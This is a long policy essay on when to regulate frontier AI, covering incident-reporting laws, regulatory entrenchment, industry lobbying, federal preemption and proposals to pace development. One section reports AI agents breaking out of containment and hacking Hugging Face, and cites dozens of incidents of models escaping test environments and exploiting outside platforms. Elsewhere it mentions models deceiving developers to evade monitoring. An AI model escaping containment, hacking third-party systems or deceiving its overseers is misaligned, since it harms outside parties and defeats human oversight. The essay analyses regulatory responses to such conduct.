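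The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A company has two days to report if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, property or the environment. Signatories also send the European AI Office a report on each model, explaining how the model complies with the company's framework. Winter and Bullock describe the information American states require as quite limited by comparison, and they approve, because few states could handle sensitive technical material securely.

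| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover |

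Receiving an incident report within 72 hours instead of 15 days matters to an official who can act within days, for instance by ordering a company to shut a model down, but SB 53 gives nobody that power. The difference hardly matters to a legislature, which needs months to pass a law.

The definition of an incident matters more. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what counts in California. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts once it has happened. The only category that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most of California's reports would therefore come after the harm, whereas in the calculation above they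 come before it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in August that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

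California responded through other channels. The attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena as OpenAI revealed more incidents, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball). He sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are, and that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

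Newsom had meanwhile ordered state agencies to draft new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026). The resulting recommendations appeared two days after the lawsuit. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It proposes wider incident reporting, state-set baseline standards, mandatory independent testing, and an emergency power to shut models down. The state could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

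The evidence that moved California in 2026 came from a public incident that the reporting law didn't cover. The reports that companies have filed under SB 53 may contain more evidence. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, which should give the first indication of how many reports there are and what they concern.

The incident also illustrates why a company might conceal a failure, since disclosure may lead to an investigation, a lawsuit and bad publicity. If a company conceals a reportable incident and the state has a one-in-five chance of finding out, the expected fine under SB 53 is at most $200,000. That is a small deterrent for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, although concealment can create other legal trouble.

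Whistleblowers make concealment riskier, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. Winter and Bullock note that the law's special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who saw something alarming would have to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report violations. But a dangerous model can be legal, so the engineer might have no violation to report.

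### What medicine and aviation learned

Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects of drugs to a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. If companies filed a random 6% of the alarms in the example, the value of the reports with L at 40 would fall from 0.53 to 0.03.

Under-reporting does the most damage when the legislature would drop a rule because no alarms are reported. Suppose that companies hide half of all alarms. With L at 40, where the legislature would do nothing without reports, the value of reports also halves, to 0.26. With L at 100, where it would otherwise adopt the rule, their value falls from 0.49 to zero, because a lack of reported alarms is no longer strong enough evidence of safety for the legislature to drop the rule.

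Drug regulators can learn a lot even when only a small fraction of cases are reported, because thousands of patients take the same drug and a rare side effect will eventually turn up in several reports. A legislature worried about a single AI disaster may get only one warning, so it needs that one to be reported. On the other hand, a few dozen companies with a legal duty to report are easier to supervise than all the doctors in a country.

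A second source of information can reveal much that voluntary reports miss. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding harm to patients in 795 records from three American hospitals. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up 4 of the 393 cases. Reviewers who searched the records for signs of trouble, such as an antidote given by a nurse, found 354. An auditor with access to an AI developer's logs could search for signs of harm in the same way.

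Aviation has done better. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way of warning other airlines' pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, which pilots distrusted because the FAA could also punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. NASA removes names and publishes what it learns, and now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

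California has copied some of this. Its reports are confidential, but they go to the state, and the attorney general, who enforces the law, can pass them on to other agencies. The reporting section has no leniency provision for companies that come forward. Leniency would be harder to justify for a large company than for a pilot, since the company may have saved money by taking the risk. A state could limit leniency to near misses reported promptly. California also collects far fewer reports of near misses, although the United crew's near miss was the most valuable thing anyone could have reported before the TWA crash.

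Some reports may be useless even if they arrive on time. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for a developer's disclosures, and a developer need only explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks. A company can comply with a document that would read the same whether its model was dangerous or not. Reports also become less informative if companies report everything, because false alarms increase. If false alarms rose from 10% to 64% of harmless cases, an alarm would no longer justify the rule even with L at 40, and the reports would be worth nothing.

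The law may also cover the wrong companies. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version had apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. SB 53 sets its threshold by computing power instead, but Winter and Bullock expect any fixed threshold of that kind to go out of date fairly quickly, and they would let an agency update it. If a quarter of the dangers that reports would have caught came from developers below the threshold, the catch rate would drop from 80% to 60%, and the value of the reports would drop from 0.53 to about 0.37 when L is 40.

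### Whether the option is real

An option needs a credible right to act later, a bounded downside and a meaningful later decision. Tewari (2026) repeats this definition from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a paper on how companies should adopt AI. People often use "option" more loosely, for any cautious first step.

The right to act later is only partly secure. State legislatures can pass stronger laws unless Congress overrides them, but each new law needs votes and a governor's signature. New York has gone furthest in avoiding this, because its regulator may consider additional reporting and publication requirements without a new law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This power lets the state gather more information, but not impose the audits that legislators removed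 from the bill.

The right is even weaker at the federal level. After Bullock (2026) restated the argument in the newsletter AI Frontiers, a reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission. The reader argued that an agency whose leaders the president can fire for any reason will struggle to build the expert staff the strategy requires.

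Reporting costs little, and a legislature can cap the cost. But the strategy also advises governments to hold off on strict rules, and any harm that occurs in the meantime counts against that advice. In the earlier example, with q at 10% and L at 1,000, that harm was enough to make waiting the worse choice. Winter and Bullock accept that a stronger response may become necessary if serious dangers appear, but they don't estimate how likely a disaster is before governments are ready.

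The most disputed condition is whether there will be a meaningful later decision. Critics worry about opposite failures, one of which is that governments will use new powers too soon. To the objection that regulators with hammers may "hallucinate nails", Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise agencies, and that reporting duties and better hiring are hard to abuse. They also left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could turn them against its opponents. Bullock adds that a capable government is in the companies' interest, since a sudden public demand for regulation would otherwise produce clumsy rules. He concedes that he can't rule out abuse.

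California gives this worry some support. Less than a year after its reporting law took effect, the governor sought the kind of emergency power that Winter and Bullock had left out. But he did so after dozens of incidents, and acting on new information is how an option is supposed to work. The proposed cap on AI that designs its successors is a better example for critics, because hacking incidents can't show that such a cap is needed.

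The other worry is that governments will never act. Another of Bullock's readers praised him for separating building capacity from using it, and said that deciding when to use it is the harder problem. Winter and Bullock would have governments regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed". They mention rules that take effect when a specified event occurs, which could solve this problem, but they don't propose an event.

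"Clear" is a demanding standard for this kind of evidence. With L at 40, an alarm justifies the rule even though the alarm has an 86% chance of being false, and a legislature that ignored such alarms would get nothing from the reports. It could avoid this by deciding which reports would trigger the rule before anyone knows which company will have to file the first one.

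## How waiting can make later regulation harder

A legislature that decides in advance which reports would trigger a rule must still be able to pass the rule when such a report arrives. Pindyck assumes in his model that it can.

Entrenchment is the loss of a government's power to control a technology while the government waits to regulate. It is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, the difficulty of controlling a technology once it is established, and for AI it could happen in several ways. Companies invest in unregulated methods, so a developer that never planned for outside auditors would have to rebuild part of its process to admit them. Users come to depend on products, and a hospital that has reorganised its records around a model will object to a rule that withdraws it. The industry gains political influence as its revenue grows. Legislators also exempt existing products, because they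 hesitate to impose new duties on something people built or bought legally.

Political weight can stop a later rule from passing. Exemptions let it pass but leave part of the harm uncovered. Sunk capital and dependent users make it more expensive and give companies and users more reason to fight it.

### Adding the lost option to the timing condition

The lost-option probability, π, is the chance that by the later decision date the legislature can no longer adopt the rule. Suppose for now that the harm cannot strike early. Then π takes the place of q in the earlier timing condition:

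Expected cost of waiting = βp(1 − π)K + pπL

With the same numbers as before (K = 1, L = 1,000, p = 2% and β = 0.95), acting now is better once π passes about 4.9%.

If the harm can also strike early, waiting works only if it doesn't and the option to regulate later survives. Acting now is justified if the chance that at least one of these conditions fails, q + π − qπ, exceeds 4.9%. If q is 2%, a π of about 3% is enough, although neither risk would be enough alone.

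π covers only cases where the danger is real, because a legislature that discovers there is no danger loses nothing by being unable to pass the rule. The fact that most bills fail doesn't make π high, because alarming evidence may give a bill votes that it lacks today, though evidence that convinces only specialists may not.

A later rule that exempts 5% of the harm is about as bad, on average, as a 5% chance of having no rule. A rising cost matters much less when the danger is unlikely, because the legislature will probably never have to pay it. In the main example, the chance of paying is only 2%, so the rule would have to become 53 times as expensive before the increase alone justified acting now.

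| What delay does to the later rule | p = 2%, L = 1,000 | p = 2%, L = 100 | p = 20%, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting now is better if the chance of losing the rule, or the share of harm exempt from it, is above | 4.9% | 49% | 4% |
| Acting now is better if the rule's cost multiplies by more than | 53 | 53 | 5.3 |

### Exemptions for old power plants

The best measurements of an exemption come from American coal plants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments set strict federal limits on sulphur dioxide from new boilers but exempted existing ones. In practice, a large new boiler needed a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust and cost between $25 million and $150 million for a 100-megawatt unit. Lawmakers expected the old boilers to close after about thirty years of operation, but more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018 (Bialek,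 Gregory and colleagues, 2022, *Still your grandfather's boiler*).

The exemption was one reason the boilers lasted. The published version of *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it added about 1,150 hours of operation a year and lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those two rates held for thirty years, 62% of exempt boilers would survive, compared with 29% of the same boilers without the exemption. The additional sulphur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year.

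The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016), an article by two critics of the exemption for old plants, blames the exemption for grave and lasting harm to public health. But Congress could still regulate those plants. In 1990 it created a trading scheme for sulphur dioxide that eventually covered most of them, and strict state rules also reduced the exemption's effect. Congress might not have passed the law without the exemption, in which case new boilers would have had no limits either.

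Old plants can still get exemptions half a century later. NRDC, which campaigns against coal, reports in *Trump Proclamation Exempts Nation’s Dirtiest Coal Plants* that the Trump administration gave 148 coal units, more than a third of the American fleet, a two-year exemption from a 2024 rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants.

Exempt AI models would probably not last nearly as long as boilers. Developers tend to replace the models on their own servers within a year or two, so an exemption for those models would mostly expire by itself. But an exemption for published weights could last indefinitely, because people can keep running their copies.

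### Companies that grow before the rules arrive

Some companies try to become hard to regulate. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes businesses in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. These companies may enter a market quickly and grow "too big to ban" before regulators can respond, or get their users to lobby for them.

Their main example is Uber, whose app connected passengers with drivers in cities that tightly regulated taxis. In 2015 the mayor of New York, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of such services. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a wait of twenty-five minutes for every ride and then directed users to a petition. It also offered free rides to people who would protest at City Hall. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan.

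Barry and Pollman acknowledge that Uber has also lost battles. It eventually lost one in New York, which stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars in 2018. Because the city had waited, the rule froze the fleet near its size at the time and left the cars already on the road. The city could still regulate after those three years, but the option had lost some of its value.

Unlike Uber, which operated in spite of existing taxi rules, developers of frontier AI models mostly had no specific safety rules to evade. Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, studied Uber's conflicts in cities, state legislatures and courts and concluded that they do not fit existing models of regulation. But frontier developers have far more users than Uber had in New York, and a rule that took a popular model offline could provoke a similar campaign. A rule that required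 a yearly audit would probably not inconvenience users enough to provoke one.

### Why sunk money keeps a policy in place

In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) argue that a policy's past existence helps it survive because of how firms respond to it. They consider the common explanation, that beneficiaries defend bad policies, incomplete. A group strong enough to defend a subsidy should also have been strong enough to obtain it in the first place, so the subsidy's earlier existence would make no difference.

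Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year in its present business. In another business it would earn $5 million without a subsidy and $17 million with one. Moving in either direction costs $3 million. The value of next year's subsidy depends on where the firm already is:

If it has not moved: 17 − 3 − 10 = $4 million

If it has moved: 17 + 3 − 10 = $10 million

A firm that has moved has already paid the cost of moving and would have to pay it again to move back. It is therefore willing to pay more for the subsidy than it was before moving, by twice the cost of a move.

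Suppose also that the subsidy costs citizens $27 million a year, and that the politician in charge would give up $2 of the country's wealth for $1 of personal gain. The firm would have to contribute $11.5 million to win the subsidy if it had not moved, and $8.5 million if it had. A firm that never had the subsidy won't pay $11.5 million, because the subsidy is worth only $4 million to it. A firm that had the subsidy last year will pay $8.5 million, because keeping it is worth $10 million. The subsidy therefore continues only because it existed before.

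The absence of a rule can persist in the same way. A developer that has built its methods around having no outside auditor would pay more to stop an audit law than it would have paid before building them. Waiting therefore gives a company more to lose from regulation, as well as time to grow richer.

Coate and Morris acknowledge that this result depends on several assumptions. Only the firm can lobby in their model, because each citizen loses too little to organise. If citizens could lobby too, they would block a subsidy that made the country poorer. The result also requires that voters do not respond by electing somebody harder to influence, and it can fail when many firms benefit and each leaves the lobbying to the others. Frontier AI has few large developers, so they can co-operate fairly easily. But their opponents, who include some of the developers, have organised too.

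### AI money in American politics

Spending on political influence has risen as the AI industry has grown. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They had spent roughly $37 million since the start of 2024, about half of it in 2026.

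Election donations are larger. AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't co-ordinate with candidates, and some went to groups that don't have to name their donors.

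Super PACs have spent money on both sides of the debate. Leading the Future, a network that started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

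By November, the AI industry's political spending looked even less effective. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and attributes this caution to the public's growing dislike of the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that month that AI money in politics was not working.

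These results suggest that π did not rise as fast as the spending, but they don't show that the spending was harmless. A legislator who watched the campaign against Bores may decide not to write a safety bill, and that decision would not show up in election results. The AI groups copied their methods from the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) argues that much of that industry's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. In 2024 its main super PAC claimed credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown. Two years later the industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning, and he won.

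Leading the Future's goal of overriding state laws threatens the option to regulate later more directly than any gradual growth in influence does. A single act of Congress could take the power to regulate away from every state, including those where the public strongly favoured a rule.

### How early rules become entrenched

A legislature that acts early can also lose the power to choose later. Coate and Morris's arithmetic applies whether a firm has invested in complying with a rule or in avoiding it. An auditing company that has hired and trained people to inspect AI developers would pay to keep the audit requirement, even if the audits found nothing. So might a developer that has already met the requirement and whose new competitors have not.

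Industry support for a rule is therefore hard to interpret. A company may favour stronger safeguards because it worries about the danger, because it already has the safeguards and its rivals don't, or for both reasons. Anthropic's support for Public First fits any of these explanations.

Rules can also unintentionally strengthen large companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how organisations use personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU residents fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose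 by 17%.

The GDPR case is weaker evidence of entrenchment than people sometimes suppose, because Johnson and colleagues also found that both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The GDPR also applies to small organisations, while the American frontier AI laws apply only above a high threshold of computing power. Small developers should therefore be protected until they approach the threshold, where they would face compliance costs for the first time. The Clean Air Act protected incumbents more directly and for much longer, because new plants had to buy scrubbers and their older competitors did not.

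A rule that protects incumbents has a higher lasting cost, K, because it raises prices and slows innovation. If this effect tripled K in the main example, acting now would be justified only if π exceeded about 15%, instead of 4.9%.

A bad standard can do more damage, because its cost grows with the size of the harm. Let b be the share of the harm that society expects to suffer because an early rule blocked a better one. It is the chance that the early rule gets stuck, multiplied by the additional harm that the better rule would have prevented. In the main example, acting now is better if

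π > 4.9% + b

Suppose the legislature has a one-in-five chance of being stuck with its first rule, and the better rule would prevent another 30% of the harm. Then b is 6%, and acting now requires a π of about 11%. An advocate of early action who worries about industry influence must also believe that this influence will not prevent a weak early rule from being strengthened later.

Fear of getting stuck can also prevent useful temporary rules. In the subsidy example, suppose the firm's move would benefit citizens by $28 million, but only in the first year. A one-year subsidy would leave everyone better off, even after the firm had paid to move there and back. But a politician who knows the firm will succeed in keeping the subsidy for a second year, at a cost of $27 million and with no benefit, may refuse to start it. A sunset clause would help only if the legislature let the law expire.

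Coate and Morris also find that persistence can make a temporary measure more powerful. If an international lender persuaded the government to suspend the subsidy for a year, the firm would return to its old business and no longer find the subsidy worth its price. A temporary security rule for AI developers could have a similar lasting effect. Once developers had rebuilt their systems to comply, they would gain little by undoing the work and have less reason to oppose a permanent version.

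### Evidence that would settle which effect is larger

Both kinds of entrenchment depend on how much companies would lose by changing course. In Coate and Morris's model, past policy has no influence on future policy if moving is free. Neither waiting nor acting early should lock in much if developers already fulfil the duty in question. If the duty would require them to rebuild their systems, both effects could be large, and it is unclear which would be larger.

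Estimates of compliance costs could show whether those costs are rising or falling. If complying with the same audit requirement would cost a developer $5 million this year and $15 million in two years, because the developer has built more around its present methods, then waiting is making the rule harder to introduce. Nobody publishes such estimates regularly. Developers know the figures best but have a reason to exaggerate them while a bill is pending, so an estimate they gave to investors would be more credible than one they gave to legislators.

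Evidence about b would come from how legislatures handle outdated provisions, such as a computing-power threshold that no longer identifies the most dangerous models. If legislators replace the threshold within a session or two, early mistakes are easy to correct. If it survives for years because companies just below it want it kept there, early rules are as hard to change as their critics fear. Colorado's quick replacement of its 2024 law suggests a low b, but companies had not yet spent years complying with that law.

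California's experience in 2026 is the closest thing to a measurement of π. After the Hugging Face attack, the state moved towards stronger rules even though the industry was richer and better organised than when SB 53 passed. Congress had the same evidence and at least 99 AI-related bills before it, but passed no equivalent law. This suggests that π is higher in Washington than in Sacramento, though one year of inaction is weak evidence because Congress is slow on most subjects. California's legislators have not yet voted on the recommendations. If they adopt an audit requirement that exempts models already in use, the option to regulate will have survived but lost some of its value, as it did in New York's streets.

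## Regulators in different jurisdictions that watch each other

The timing calculations so far describe one legislature deciding alone. But California, New York, Illinois and the European Union can see one another's rules, and what one government does changes the best choice for the rest. Suppose California's law already prevented nine tenths of the harm everywhere, because the same developers serve every state. In the main example (K = 1, L = 1,000, p = 2%), a second state's law would then address a remaining loss of only 100. The probability of early harm needed to justify acting now would rise from 4.9% to 49.5%.

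Economists study such decisions as option games, in which several parties hold options and each one's best time to act depends on what the others do. For years, firms in almost all option models decided when to invest without considering their competitors. Grenadier (2000), in *Option Exercise Games*, called this a notable failure of the approach. Azevedo and Paxson (2010) date the first model of interacting firms to 1993.

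Smit and Trigeorgis's *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value of Technology Investments* describes how a firm can adapt to news by waiting but can discourage competitors by committing early. For instance, Philips could have kept Sony from building a large compact disc plant by building one first. But if both firms invest at once, both may end up worse off.

### Two games between regulators

Suppose two states are considering an audit rule for AI developers. Adopting the rule early costs a state 3 but shows how well audits work. The results are public, so this information is worth 5 to each state. A state that acts gets 5 − 3 = 2 whatever the other does, while a state that waits gets 5 if the other acts and 0 if it doesn't.

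Each state hopes that the other will go first. If it is obvious which one should, that state acts and the other waits. If it isn't, the states may end up in a mixed equilibrium, in which each acts with a probability (a) that makes the other indifferent between acting and waiting:

Value of acting = 2

Value of waiting = 5 × a

The two are equal when a = 0.4. The chance that neither state acts is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, even though both would be better off if either acted.

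The chance that nobody acts rises with the number of states watching each other, and with ten it is 57%. A cheaper rule lowers that chance a lot. If the rule cost 1 instead of 3, each of two states would act with probability 0.8, and neither would act only 4% of the time.

Now suppose the states care about whose rule becomes the standard. A state that moves alone gets 6, because companies build their procedures around its rule, and the follower gets 1. If both move, companies face two different rules and each state gets 2. If both wait, each gets 0. Moving is better whether the other state waits (6 against 0) or moves (2 against 1), so both move at once.

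| What the states do | Payoffs when each waits to learn | Payoffs when each races to set the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Both act | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| One acts | 2 for that state, 5 for the other | 6 for that state, 1 for the other |
| Neither acts | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In both games, the total payoff is 4 if both states act, 7 if one does and 0 if neither does. The games differ only in who gets the larger share of the 7. If it goes to the state that waits, there may be no rule. If it goes to the state that acts, both states regulate, though the total would be higher if only one did. In either game the states could agree that one of them will act and then split the 7 equally.

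The race can also destroy the value of waiting. Suppose both states would learn enough by waiting to write much better rules, worth 4 to each. Each would still do better by moving, whether the other waits (6 against 4) or moves (2 against 1). Both therefore rush and get 2, although both would be better off if both waited. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, calls the effect of competition on the timing of investment "dramatic". A legislature can lose an option when another government moves, so that risk belongs in the lost-option probability, π.

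### What governments and companies have done

The EU is the usual example of a government that gains by moving first. Companies often apply its rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than several, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". The effect should apply well to frontier AI, because the tests a developer runs for European regulators also cover the same model when it is released elsewhere.

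Foreign legislatures have been slower to copy the EU's rules. California, New York and Illinois have relied mainly on disclosure, while the EU also regulates what a safety framework must contain. The EU may still influence what companies do, but it has not set the standard for American law. So the first mover's prize in the example, six times the follower's, looks too large for this case.

American states have copied one another more closely. New York modeled its reporting duty on California's, and Illinois added an audit. Both states learned from the wording of earlier laws and the politics of passing them, but had little or no evidence about whether those laws worked. New York's governor signed its law in December 2025, before California's had taken effect. Illinois legislators voted in May 2026, and California's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027.

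*Information Revelation Through Option Exercise* describes how parties that infer what others know from their actions may ignore their own information and follow the crowd. If states do this, a fourth or fifth state with a similar law would add very little evidence that the design is good.

Most states have passed no frontier AI law. The waiting game explains this only for states that want the information and expect someone else to produce it. Other states may hold back because they have no frontier developers, or because their legislators don't think the danger is real.

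Companies sometimes threaten to leave a jurisdiction that regulates them. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. A company that earns 10 in a market and would pay 3 to comply has no reason to leave. The threat is more credible in a small market, or when the company can escape a rule by moving its offices. Opponents of California's SB 1047 warned in 2024 that developers would move away. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were.

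A company can also challenge a law in court. Elon Musk's xAI and the federal Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 law before the legislature replaced it. The suits may have sped up the change, but the governor had wanted revisions from the start.

### Federal override of state laws

The federal government could take the decision away from the states. Through November 2026 its main attempts had not involved a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws on AI, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement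 under which federal law would displace a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

Congress does have that power but has not used it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and independent verification with a three-year limit on state rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought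 that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws.

The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. In return, the federal government would gain an emergency power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)).

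If "new" in the bill means "adopted after the federal law", a state that expects the bill to pass has a reason to legislate first, even if it would otherwise have waited for evidence. The bill would then cause the kind of rush that its supporters want to prevent.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised explanation that calls for "floor preemption", in which a federal minimum would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's sponsors are rewriting it to protect stronger state rules.

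The choice between a floor and a ceiling probably matters more to the option to regulate later than any other choice in the bill. A ceiling raises π to 100% for every state on the subjects it covers, for as long as it lasts. A floor leaves the states' options intact, and it would also end the waiting game, because one federal rule would produce information for everybody. Courts would still have to decide whether some state laws were "more protective" than the federal one. For example, a state might require incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, while the federal law required audits and allowed 15 days for reports.

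### Proposals to pace AI development

Governments and companies also watch their rivals' progress in AI itself. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also reports critics' warning that intervention could mainly protect incumbent companies.

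The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group, had published four options for American companies in August:

- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research;
- a rule that companies may do AI research only with models that are, say, nine months old;
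- a cap on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

Each option slows the companies it covers, which gives a foreign rival time to catch up. The project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted.

### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

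A government that paces its developers therefore makes two promises: that monthly danger will stay below a ceiling, and that the delay will not hand the lead to a rival. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a government can keep both. (Li Gan is not the Joshua Gans whose model of AI adoption appeared earlier.)

The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of an irreversible loss of control. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which lowers the danger of every later AI system, multiplying it by e^(−S). The unknown is how much knowledge a month of safety research produces.

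In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The deadline allows any level of capability to arrive at most 12 months late, so development may last 18 + 12 = 30 months. Simply operating the final model, with no safety knowledge, would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Keeping the ceiling therefore requires

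S ≥ ln(57) ≈ 4.05

If all computing power went to safety research, knowledge would grow by at most 0.236 a month at the productivity Gan assumes. Reaching 4.05 would take 17.2 months. If research were less productive, it would take proportionally longer, and it would no longer fit into 30 months once productivity fell below

17.2 / 30 ≈ 57% of the assumed value

Below 57%, no rule can meet both commitments, so the government must loosen the ceiling, accept a longer delay or find a better way to do safety research.

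Productivity at 57% of the assumed value isn't enough in practice, because a laboratory that did only safety research would never build the final model. Gan's workable policy is to use all computing power for safety research for 12 months, then repeat the normal development path. Total computing power quadruples in that year, so the laboratory can then develop models at the usual pace with 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. Gan doesn't establish whether any policy would work between 57% and 69%.

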